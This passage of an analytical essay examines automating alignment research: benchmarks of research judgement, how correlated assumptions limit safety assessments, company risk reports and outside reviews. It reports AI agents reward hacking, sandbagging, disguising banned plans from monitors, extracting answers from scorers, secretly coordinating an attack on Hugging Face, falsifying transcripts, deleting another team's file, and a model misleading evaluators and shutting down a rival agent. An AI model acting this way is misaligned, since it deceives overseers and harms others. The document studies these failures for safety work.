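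The unaided result comes from a single run. The detailed direction was always given together with the chosen sources, so their effects can't be separated. A harder benchmark also isn't necessarily more meaningful. The same model wrote and certified the benchmarks, so it could have had the same blind spots in both roles. The researchers conclude that nobody yet knows how to delegate the judgement of which problems are meaningful.

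They found a similar weakness when they asked models to read other agents' research. Their benchmark, HackBench, contains 169 transcripts of agents doing machine learning research, each with at least one reward hack. In 41 of them the agent cheated on its own, and in the other 128 the researchers inserted the cheating. The typical transcript has 264 commands, one of which is a hack, and the model has to identify the hacks. Its F1 score combines the share of flagged commands that are hacks with the share of hacks it finds. A model that flags the one hack and one harmless command scores 67 out of 100. The best model, Opus 5, averaged 65.

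Spotting a hack often takes scientific judgement. In one example, an agent forced its predictions to match the proportions of each answer it knew were in the test set. This looks like ordinary modelling unless you ask whether a real user would have that information. HackBench has no honest transcripts, so it doesn't measure how often a monitor would wrongly accuse an honest agent.

### Judging arguments and proposals

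Conceptual questions rarely have agreed answers, but experts can still rate the arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents a measure of models' conceptual skill based largely on such ratings. Its main component, LMCA, has 560 short texts that take a position on topics such as decision theory or the risks of advanced AI, and 1,461 arguments against them. According to Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its ratings of the arguments and the experts' ratings.

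On the whole index, which also tests logical consistency and decision theory, Opus 5 scored 73.6 in August 2026. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91, because human ratings are noisy. The best models' scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and models may reach the limit on LMCA around August 2027. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) found little sign in its rankings that safety training makes models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, since newer and larger models generally did better.

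So AI systems are getting better at something close to philosophy, as Carlsmith suspected they would. But Cooper rated nearly all the arguments, so a perfect score would mean agreeing with one expert. Other experts who rated the same arguments mostly agreed with Cooper much more than models did, which makes this less of a problem.

Models do much worse at choosing between research projects. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher had preferred. Other experienced researchers agreed with the recorded preference 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance, and no other model clearly beat chance. Swapping the order of the proposals could also change a model's prediction, in some cases shifting its stated probability by 25 percentage points.

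When ten safety researchers first rated the proposals, their preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Agreement rose to 68% where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, but this was true of only 65 of 353 comparisons. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from the strongly confident judgements that also had a large gap in scores. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it means that models are tested on the minority of choices where experts have a clear view. For most of the others, there may be no shared expert judgement for an AI system to learn.

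Longer deliberation among models doesn't seem to make up for weak judgement. In *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), one copy of a model looked for counterexamples to a definition and another repaired the definition, repeatedly, for 20 concepts. Alignment researchers would need to refine definitions of concepts such as scheming in the same way. An AI judge accepted about twice as many of the counterexamples as human experts did, and further rounds made the definitions longer but not more accurate.

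### Leike's workarounds

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, although his team's research on overseeing capable models focused on them for much of the year. The team's best guess is that reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks it had labels for, so methods that improve a model's reasoning don't help either. TASTE may be a better testing ground, because Fable 5's accuracy on it rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. However, Fable 5 was the only model that consistently improved with more effort.

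Leike doesn't think the lack of progress has to stop automated research. He first suggests working where researchers already have a measure, such as PGR for weak-to-strong training or automated attacks for testing the safeguards around an untrusted model. Elsewhere, people could write a rubric, let agents optimise against it, see how they exploit it, and rewrite it until it is hard to cheat. This will probably work for faults that a reader can recognise after the fact, but it is less promising for judgements on which readers agree only slightly more often than chance.

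He also proposes training models on examples of good research taste. Baig and colleagues tried a weak version of this by showing models examples of researchers' preferences. This helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5, and the models often used the examples to learn which techniques a particular researcher liked. Training on many more examples might work better.

His remaining suggestion is to have models try many ideas, including ones a person with taste would skip, and then filter the results. This works only as well as the judge doing the filtering.

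### Learning to judge from work that can be checked

Carlsmith proposes a two-step response to the shortage of judges. Developers would first automate empirical alignment research, which they can check, then use the automated researchers to find better ways of judging conceptual alignment research. Anthropic has described a concrete version, in which developers would use the weak-to-strong methods that agents find to train agents on fuzzier tasks, such as judging how to scope a research project.

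The plan is not circular, because people may be able to build a system that does conceptual research without doing much of that research themselves, just as they might build an AI physicist without first doing much physics. But it depends on skills carrying over from questions with known answers to questions without them. Carlsmith suggests measuring this in stages. If people can grade physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. Success would be some evidence that the model could also handle the third.

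He proposes other tests in which somebody knows the answer but the participants don't:

- Hold recent results in string theory out of a model's training, and see whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce them.
- Train a model only on data up to some date and have it forecast what happened next.
- Plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments, and see whether AI help lets people find mistakes they had missed.

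Agents could run such experiments in large numbers, and invent new ones.

Early results on carry-over are mixed at best. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests two families of methods for getting true answers from a model when people can't supply labels. Easy-to-hard methods train on simple questions (in this case, which of two numbers is larger) and apply the result to harder ones. Unsupervised methods use no labels and look for answers the model holds confidently and consistently. Both had done well on standard benchmarks, so Canavan and colleagues built harder tests that resemble real use.

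In one test, the methods had to pick the correct solution to a school maths problem, and the accuracy of most fell by more than ten percentage points when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions. In another, they had to judge whether political statements were factually correct, and the answers from nearly all of them matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth. The methods had picked up whatever feature was most prominent inside the model.

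The test closest to conceptual research mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no agreed right answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncommitted about the opinions. Canavan and colleagues scored this so that an ideal method would get near 100% and one equally confident about both would get 50%. Every easy-to-hard or unsupervised method scored below 60%, including some that were good at the maths. A user would have had no warning when a method moved on to questions with no agreed answer.

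One encouraging result was that a probe trained only on comparing numbers could also tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. It ranked a safe example above a malicious one 87% of the time in a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 67% of the time in one with 8 billion. Carry-over may therefore improve as models do. The study used models from 2024 that answered without reasoning, and it did not include weak-to-strong training, so we can infer little from it about the methods that Anthropic's agents found.

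Even with better methods, the plan's second step would have a problem. Researchers can confirm carry-over only on questions that have answers, and those questions may differ in kind from the rest. In the probe example, researchers asked for both the lies that are easy to detect and the ones that are hard to detect. Success on the hard ones shows that the probe can handle difficulty, but not that it would work on a model that had its own reasons to lie. A reader of Leike's post raised a related worry. People's explanations of proofs and code now help to connect a model's loose judgements to its checkable work, but models will have fewer such explanations to learn from once they go beyond what people have done.

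Checking whether a model's answers are consistent is a partial test of its reasoning that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If a model gives a 30% probability that a training method produces scheming, and a 40% probability that it produces scheming and that an audit misses it, at least one figure is wrong. One component of the Conceptual Reasoning Index uses hundreds of consistency constraints like this. Failing them is a good reason to distrust a model's reasoning on a subject, but a model can pass them all and still be wrong.

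The two-step plan is therefore more plausible for fuzzy questions that experts could answer with enough time than for those they would still disagree on. People can collect a few of these time-consuming answers and check whether a method reproduces them. If experts would still disagree, researchers can at best show that a method has worked everywhere anyone could test it.

### Choosing what to measure

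Until something better exists, people will mostly have to choose the measures. Cotton-Barratt argues that the prospect of cheap automated experiments makes it more urgent to specify the right metrics. Agents can work as hard on a bad measure as on a good one, so an error that would once have wasted a month of one researcher's time can now misdirect thousands of hours of work.

By a rough calculation, the number of researchers needed to design new measures could grow quickly as developers run more agents. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, nine agents took five days to bring the score close to its maximum. If that is typical, and a researcher needs two weeks to design and check a new measure, a team of nine agents would need 2.8 researchers to keep it supplied with measures. A developer with 1,000 agents would need about 310.

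Agents can reduce that number by doing part of the design, as the Meta study found when people told them clearly what to build. They are less able to notice that a measure is missing. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too recent to have a benchmark, and an agent told to raise scores on existing benchmarks has no reason to look for them. Someone also has to notice when a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure, as when the repairs for deception did much better on the benchmarks than in the audits.

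Suppose Leike's team spends 5% of its research time on decisions based on taste. If agents did everything else instantly, the team would work 20 times as fast and spend all its time on those decisions.

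## Turning many results into one safety judgement

Agents can produce more alignment results than people can read, and somebody still has to decide from those results whether the next system is safe to use. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues outline, this decision rests on the **overall safety assessment**, an estimate of how likely the next agent is not to be scheming. It can be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. A useful assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated, which means that if assessors gave each of a hundred systems a 2% chance of scheming, about two would be schemers. If the next agent will also do alignment research, the assessors have to estimate whether people can judge its research well enough to assess the agent after it.

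The plan could fail because agents deliberately sabotage the research. It could also fail because nobody finds a way to align the next system, in which case the developer would at least know it had failed. A May 2026 paper by Bowkis and colleagues is about a different failure, in which agents that aren't scheming produce a convincing but wrong assessment, and the developer deploys a misaligned system believing it is safe.

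### Errors in a single result

Alignment researchers mostly study stand-ins for the real system, so they have to judge how much they can learn about it from each result. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make this judgement badly. An agent that learns from people's ratings of research will then make the same mistakes, and human reviewers will tend to miss them.

Science has often recovered from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Physics recovers from such errors because physicists can easily test most hypotheses. Hypotheses in psychology are harder to test, and the field has corrected itself less well. In alignment, people may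 discover that an assessment was overconfident by deploying a misaligned system, and they may not get a second attempt.

This is too pessimistic about today's systems. Mythos 5's attack on a real software project did no harm but still corrected people's beliefs about how the next model might behave. But some errors, such as a wrong belief about how a superhuman system would hide its aims, may never show up in weaker systems and could last until a failure is too serious to recover from.

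Errors will also spread further once agents design the measures. In weak-to-strong training, people chose the score, performance gap recovered, and agents then raised it. If an agent proposes a measure with a subtle flaw, the flaw will affect every later study that optimises for it.

### Why an agent's errors may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect people to miss more errors in an agent's research than in a human's.

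Training on human approval can remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the rest. Suppose that every 100 papers contain 10 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 10 subtle errors, of which they catch 10%. Reviewers find 10 errors and miss 10. If training then cuts the obvious errors to one and leaves the subtle ones alone, reviewers find about two errors and miss about nine. The work looks five times cleaner, but almost as many errors get through. The research is no worse than before, but the number of errors reviewers find is no longer a useful warning of how many they miss.

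Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which the model being tested could read. This mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it, but others are harder to look for, since models can recognise who wrote a text from clues that a human reviewer wouldn't check.

A third reason is that agents' results are more alike. Copies of one model share their weights, training data and training process, so they are likely to share mistakes. Anthropic's unguided agents converged on a few similar ideas, which supports this.

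The amount of research matters too, because reviewers under pressure check less carefully and because the number of pairs of papers that might share a fault grows faster than the number of papers. Ten papers form 45 such pairs, and a thousand form 499,500.

Finally, a solution for aligning superintelligence may rest on arguments or concepts that people can't follow at all. This is mostly a future problem, though Arcadia Impact's researchers already had trouble following their agents' descriptions of what the agents had done.

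### Errors in combining results

Even if every study is correct, assessors can combine them wrongly. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that they initially give the next agent a 20% chance of scheming. The agent then takes part in ten studies and passes them all. An aligned system would pass each study 90% of the time, and a scheming one 30% of the time.

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds. The starting odds of scheming are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A schemer is a third as likely as an aligned system to pass a study (0.3/0.9), so if the studies are independent, each pass divides the odds by three:

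0.25 × (1/3)^10 ≈ 0.0000042

The probability of scheming is now about 0.0004%, or 1 in 236,000.

Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same assumption, for example that the system can't tell when it is being tested. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, and if it is, a schemer passes each study 90% of the time, just as an aligned system does. In that case the passes are no evidence at all. The odds become

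0.25 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1/3)^10) ≈ 0.025

which is a probability of about 2.4%, nearly 6,000 times the first answer.

| Studies passed | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if they share an assumption with a 10% chance of being false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 2.4% |

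More studies of the same kind barely help after the first five. No number of them can lower the odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten, because there is a 10% chance that all of them are uninformative. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 1% chance of scheming therefore can't get below about 0.1%. This limit is a serious problem for a plan whose main advantage is that agents can run many studies cheaply.

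Evidence that doesn't rely on the same assumption helps much more. A pass on one additional study of this kind, with the same pass rates, would lower the probability of scheming from 2.4% to 0.8%. If five of the ten studies relied on one assumption and five on another, each with a separate 10% chance of being false, ten passes would lower it to about 0.3%. Assessors could do about as well with the original ten studies by investigating their shared assumption until they were 99% sure of it. They would need to be about 96% sure to get the probability below 1%.

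The calculation is easy because the shared assumption is known and the chance that it is wrong has been given a number. In practice, assessors may not know that the assumption exists. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the persona selection model, the theory that training draws out one of the characters a model learned to imitate from human writing. The overlap is easy to spot if the papers mention the theory, but the agents and their reviewers may share it only as an unstated habit of thought.

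Checking whether errors are related in each pair of studies isn't enough either. For example, imagine that two fair coin tosses determine which of three studies are wrong. Study A is wrong if the first coin lands heads, B is wrong if the second lands heads, and C is wrong if the two match. Any two of these errors are independent, yet all three studies are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as three independent studies would be. The way errors are related can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training to protect its aims (gradient hacking), every study that assumed this was impossible fails at once.

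Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies have a partial solution. They draw a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which claims depend on which others, and calculate the overall probability from it. The calculation accounts only for the dependencies included in the diagram.

Assessors could also rely on a few key studies, which would make the dependencies easier to see, but if an agent picks the studies, assessors have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could instead periodically run a small number of new studies designed to capture what a large body of research has found. These would be scored on how well a separate agent can predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. People could read these few studies carefully. But the score rewards agreement with the original research, so a false assumption behind the original conclusions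 could carry over into the new studies.

### Assumptions that real evidence shares

The assumption that systems can't recognise tests is a current concern for the companies. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes evidence from fixed sets of test tasks, from watching how models behave in training and real work, and from AI auditors that search for ways to make a model misbehave. OpenAI considers the three together stronger than any one alone, which is right to the extent that their weaknesses differ.

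Some of the weaknesses are the same, such as models recognising a fixed test as a test. OpenAI also replays real conversations with a new model while another model simulates the responses of software tools, and it acknowledges that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal the simulation. Watching models do real work mostly avoids this problem, so it is the closest thing OpenAI has to the extra study that doesn't rely on the assumption. Its other limits are that serious failures are rare, monitors miss some of them, and OpenAI's staff use the models differently from its customers.

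OpenAI has also checked the assumption directly. Models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more in real use than in comparable test cases, so testing made them look worse. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in real use. This is good evidence that the tests can rank models on common, minor misconduct, but much weaker evidence about a model that behaves well in tests in order to misbehave later, because such a model would also behave well in most of its real work.

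According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. The company also thinks models may understand its monitoring better than it realises. If so, evidence from tests and confidence in monitoring could fail together. In the example, raising the estimated chance of this from 10% to 40% would give a floor of 9%, however many tests the system passed.

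Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* also points to the assumption that a model with good initial motives will keep them. The post argues that a model can develop dangerous motives while in use, that these can spread widely, and that this is the most plausible way for models to become consistently hostile in the near future. Most risk reports don't address this, though the post says Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos does so reasonably well. Studies that finish before release can't detect such a change, however many there are.

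### Teaching agents to judge what people can't

If people judge these questions badly, developers can't fix the problem by training agents on people's answers. Bowkis and colleagues see two alternatives. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and rely on **generalisation**, where skills carry over to harder tasks, or use **scalable oversight**, methods that let people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided.

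On generalisation, the paper distinguishes the true task from the training proxy, an easier task used in its place. For example, if the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that predicts these results well may have learned what drives a model's behaviour, which would help it design the experiment.

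The open problem is checking that the skill carries over to the true task when nobody can grade it. The proxy is also limited by the quality of the existing tests. If a model gives honest answers because it recognises the test, an agent that correctly predicts it will pass gets full marks without learning anything about what the model does elsewhere.

Some people expect reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of checkable tasks to solve this problem by itself, and models are already good at some tasks without clear criteria, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can rate writing fairly reliably, so developers have probably been training models on it directly. This seems right, and it fits Canavan and colleagues' finding that methods trained on easy questions often picked up a prominent but irrelevant feature of harder ones. One solution would be a theory that can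 predict how training generalises, but Pachocki doesn't expect the field to have one soon without help from more powerful AI. The other is to find a way to grade the true task, which is the aim of scalable oversight.

Some forms of oversight simply help human judges. A company can choose and train its judges better, make agents point out the decisions that matter most in a study, or have experts revise their estimates in structured rounds. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will be enough, so they turn to methods that break a question into parts. The best known is debate, which works roughly like this:

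1. One AI defends a claim, for example that a detector would catch a model that was lying, and sets out the steps of its argument.
2. An opposing AI attacks the step it considers weakest.
3. The first AI defends that step with a more detailed argument, and the opponent attacks the weakest point in that.
4. They continue until the dispute is over something small, such as whether a particular test set contained duplicates, and a person decides who is right.

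The person never has to follow the whole argument. If the opponent is competent and motivated to win, it will attack the step most likely to be false, and a deductive argument fails if any step is false.

Debate has a problem even before anyone combines the parts, because some parts are still matters of judgement. For example, a judge might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model is to a much larger one, and experts would disagree. Breaking up the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

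The harder problem is that a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, so it isn't a deductive argument. In the example with ten studies, a judge could examine all ten, correctly find nothing wrong with any of them, and arrive at an estimate of 0.0004%. A good opponent would instead challenge whether the studies are independent. The judge would then have to decide how likely the shared assumption is to be false. The overall estimate is about 0.2% if that chance is 1%, and 2.4% if it is 10%. Debate would have raised the right question, which is valuable, but the judge would have no reliable way to answer it.

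As of May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues knew of no oversight method that handled this satisfactorily. They propose developing one on tasks that experts can grade but non-experts can't, and measuring how much each method helps the non-experts. They also suggest a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with help from agents.

### Whether human research is any better

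An obvious reply is that human research has all these faults too. People judge stand-ins badly, share assumptions and miss one another's mistakes, as the history of the aether shows. If humans would produce an equally flawed assessment without agents, the argument is an objection to building superintelligence and has little bearing on automation. Bowkis and colleagues concede that human research contains such errors and claim only that agents' errors may be harder to find.

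The calculation gives a way to test the reply. With many studies, the remaining odds of scheming are about the starting odds multiplied by the chance that a shared assumption is false. Human research is therefore safer only to the extent that people are less likely than agents to share a false assumption. If that chance is 10% for people and 20% for agents, many successful studies leave a 2.4% chance of scheming with human research and 4.8% with agents. The risk with agents is about twice as high, well short of an order of magnitude. The difference is larger if people work within two separate frameworks and agents work within one, because human research could then bring the probability down to about 0.25%.

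People may be more varied than copies of a model. Soares complained that talented alignment researchers wouldn't join one another's programmes, which slows their research but makes their mistakes less likely to coincide. However, the field is small, its members read the same papers, and a few companies employ many of them. Nobody has measured how often two alignment researchers make the same mistake compared with two copies of a model, although the experiment would be fairly cheap.

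Agents have advantages here too. A developer can have a hundred agents redo an assessment under a different assumption, which few human scientists would agree to do with their own work. It can also plant errors in the agents' papers and measure how many the reviewers catch. Using agents from several companies might make the agents' own errors less alike, although models trained on much the same text will still share some faults.

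So the reply succeeds against a strong version of the argument, which holds that automation is what makes safety assessments untrustworthy. It gives less support to the plan itself, because automated assessments that are as good as human ones still fall short of the required standard if the human ones do. Automation also leaves less time to discover mistakes. Physicists took 18 years to get from Michelson and Morley's result to special relativity, whereas an agent may be building its own successor within months.

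### A risk report under review

Companies already write overall safety assessments of a kind. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) outlines the company's argument about sabotage by its own models. One claim concerned what to expect before looking at test results, based on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model that is good at research. Another was that the company's alignment tests showed no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals.

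The two claims are different kinds of evidence, which the calculation favours. They aren't fully independent, though, because Anthropic's experience with earlier models came partly from similar tests. Mythos 5 then weakened both, since earlier models' good record had not predicted its behaviour. In August Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to ITmedia's Japanese article *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, the reasons included the model's attempts to mislead evaluators about its work and a test in which it shut down a competing agent.

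Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August assessment for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

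They also weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is a serious criticism, because a reassuring result means little if the method would probably have produced it even if the risk were high. Suppose a method gives a rating of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the risk was high would still put it at about 16% after seeing a "low" rating.

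An argument from limited capabilities avoids much of this trouble, since a system that can't do great harm is fairly safe whatever its aims. But it assumes that models show their full abilities in tests, and Anthropic warns that a model could deliberately underperform. The argument also stops working once models become capable enough to do great harm. In November, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) had found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the same risk.

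The October review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The internal version included examples, left out of the public one, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the public version would probably have reached a more favourable conclusion.

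Outsiders can also test individual parts of an assessment. METR's *Updates* page describes a study, published in March 2026, in which a staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, run with someone from Redwood Research, that also found new weaknesses. Such exercises test whether the monitoring works as the companies assume, so they can improve an assessment more than another set of passed tests would.

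Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks the field isn't ready for audits in the usual sense. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to verify. It is also hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge it and see which evaluators are competent.

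Publishing the evidence would bring in people who don't share a company's assumptions or incentives, and they are the most likely to notice an assumption that everyone inside has missed. But publication conflicts with commercial secrecy. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a separate report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the report because it considered the data proprietary and useful to competitors.

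## Whether automated researchers cheat or withhold work

The agents in the previous section made honest mistakes. An agent may also cheat on its research, or deliberately do it worse than it could.

Reward hacking, where an agent raises its score without doing the intended work, can look like scheming. Suppose a developer asks an agent to build a detector for models that lie. A reward-hacking agent might tune the detector to the test questions, which the developer could discover by trying new ones. A scheming agent could deliver a detector that works on every question the developer thinks of but fails on the agent's own successor.

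Carlsmith compares the difference between reward hackers and schemers to the difference between an employee who wants a good performance review and one who wants the company to fail. A reward hacker will usually cheat on a test that rewards cheating, even if the test exists to reveal cheaters, whereas a schemer can pass up the reward and wait. Peer review in physics and biology offers little guidance on schemers because it has rarely had to deal with colleagues who were trying to ruin the field.

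Scheming is worst in research that people can't check, where they have to judge the agent by its record on work they can check. A reward hacker's record is somewhat informative, although the agent may write to please its readers where their approval is the only reward. A schemer's good record is almost no evidence that it can be trusted with uncheckable work, because it would behave well on checkable work in order to be given the rest.

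A schemer may also hold back good ideas, which researchers call sandbagging. Reviewers can reject bad research, but they can't recover a good result that the agent never handed in. Scheming weakens one of Carlsmith's reasons for optimism, that companies will have to learn to judge AI research in every science, because an agent could do excellent biology and deliberately poor alignment research.

### Cheating in the two Anthropic experiments

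Wen and colleagues worked hard to make their weak-to-strong task resistant to cheating, but the agents found several ways around it:

- They found patterns in the data. The most common answer to a maths problem was often correct, and on the coding task the agents worked out which programs came from the same model and how reliable that model was.
- They trained a method with many random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run), kept the luckiest model, and used it to train the next one.
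- They recovered answers from the scoring server by changing single predictions and watching whether the score rose. They saved this for the five questions they were least sure about.
- On the coding task they ran the programs, which told them which ones worked without any help from the weak teacher or the strong student.

No one on the team had predicted these hacks, and when the team patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. With higher limits, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated anyway. This is a problem for the whole approach, because the frequent scores that let agents improve so fast also leak the answers.

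Some of this can happen without a bad motive. Any sensible programmer would run a program to see whether it works. Doing so counts as cheating here only because it bypasses the weak teacher, so the result doesn't show how people could supervise a stronger system.

The second experiment closed some of these routes. Agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. The monitor still read the code for banned data, and another monitor rejected any method whose code did something materially different from what the agent had described. Agents needed new approval if they edited the code.

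After each run, Chen and colleagues also searched the agents' full transcripts, including their reasoning, for cheating. The transcripts were too long to read at once, so Claude Sonnet 5 rated them in chunks for suspicion, from 1 to 5. If any chunk was rated 4 or higher, Claude Opus 4.8 read the whole transcript. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%.

In 26 of the 39, the agent reran an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten methods used training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. Some methods fell into more than one category, so between 13 and 18, about 1% of the total, involved something worse than a rerun. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard,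 and Chen and colleagues reported none of them as a winner.

### What the monitoring could have caught

The 2.4% is a minimum. If the monitor caught 80% of the cheating, the true rate was about 3%, and if it caught 20%, the rate was about 12%. The agents it did catch were easy to catch because they wrote down what they were doing. Chen and colleagues say their agents were "not strongly trying to evade detection" and that a more reward-seeking researcher could do worse, for example by tampering with the scoring.

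The monitors and the agents were also closely related models. Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cheating. If it tends to find a certain excuse convincing, it may do so in all three roles. Mythos 5's excuses raised a similar worry about Anthropic's routine monitor.

The monitor was not looking for withheld work. Its instructions list ten kinds of cheating, from reading secret test data to forging results, plus a catch-all for any other way of raising the score without making the model safer. Sandbagging lowers the score, so the catch-all doesn't cover it. The best method for sycophancy left most of the gap open, and the cheating rate in the transcripts doesn't show whether a more willing agent would have closed more of it. However, the agents' methods beat every human idea they competed with, which would be surprising if the agents were holding back a lot.

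### Cheating outside alignment research

The agents in these experiments ran on models that are now several versions old. The security company Gray Swan publishes cheating rates for newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test covers 25 ordinary tasks in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

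The table's middle column gives Gray Swan's rates, some of them as reported in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The last column is a rough calculation of how often a project of ten such tasks would include at least one cheat, if each task carried the same independent risk.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Ten-task projects with at least one cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% |
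| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 87% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99% |

The risk surely varies by task, so the last column is only a guide. The differences between models are encouraging because they suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce ordinary cheating. But even at a rate of 0.8%, models would cheat in 8,000 of a million runs, and a developer would have to find those runs.

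Questioning agents is not a reliable way to find out whether they cheated. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and every one tried to cheat. The Decoder reported that when the institute questioned the models afterwards, they described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases. One model, given a task that a configuration error had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test systems and set off a security alert. The institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

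An impossible task also started the most serious case of 2026. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks turned out to have no solution. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

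METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which a Redwood Research researcher helped to write, concluded that the agents mainly seemed to want to learn how the scorer worked. They had little need to steal answers, because within hours they had found a way to generate them. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who hadn't used the intended flaw, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer and falsify the record of what they had done. They could have passed without any of this later effort. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small.

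The motive was that of reward hacking, on a huge scale, but the agents behaved more like the schemers people fear. They worked in secret for days, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Alignment agents usually share a forum too, and anyone who monitors them through their transcripts is assuming that the transcripts are accurate.

The finding about motive is a judgement, though a well-informed one. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their data also missed a small part of the activity.

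No one has shown that today's agents are scheming in the full sense. In June, METR (2026) reported that agents on hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of agents taking extreme actions to gain long-term power. But cheating may lead to worse behavior. An Anthropic study from August found that models that learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misalignment, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

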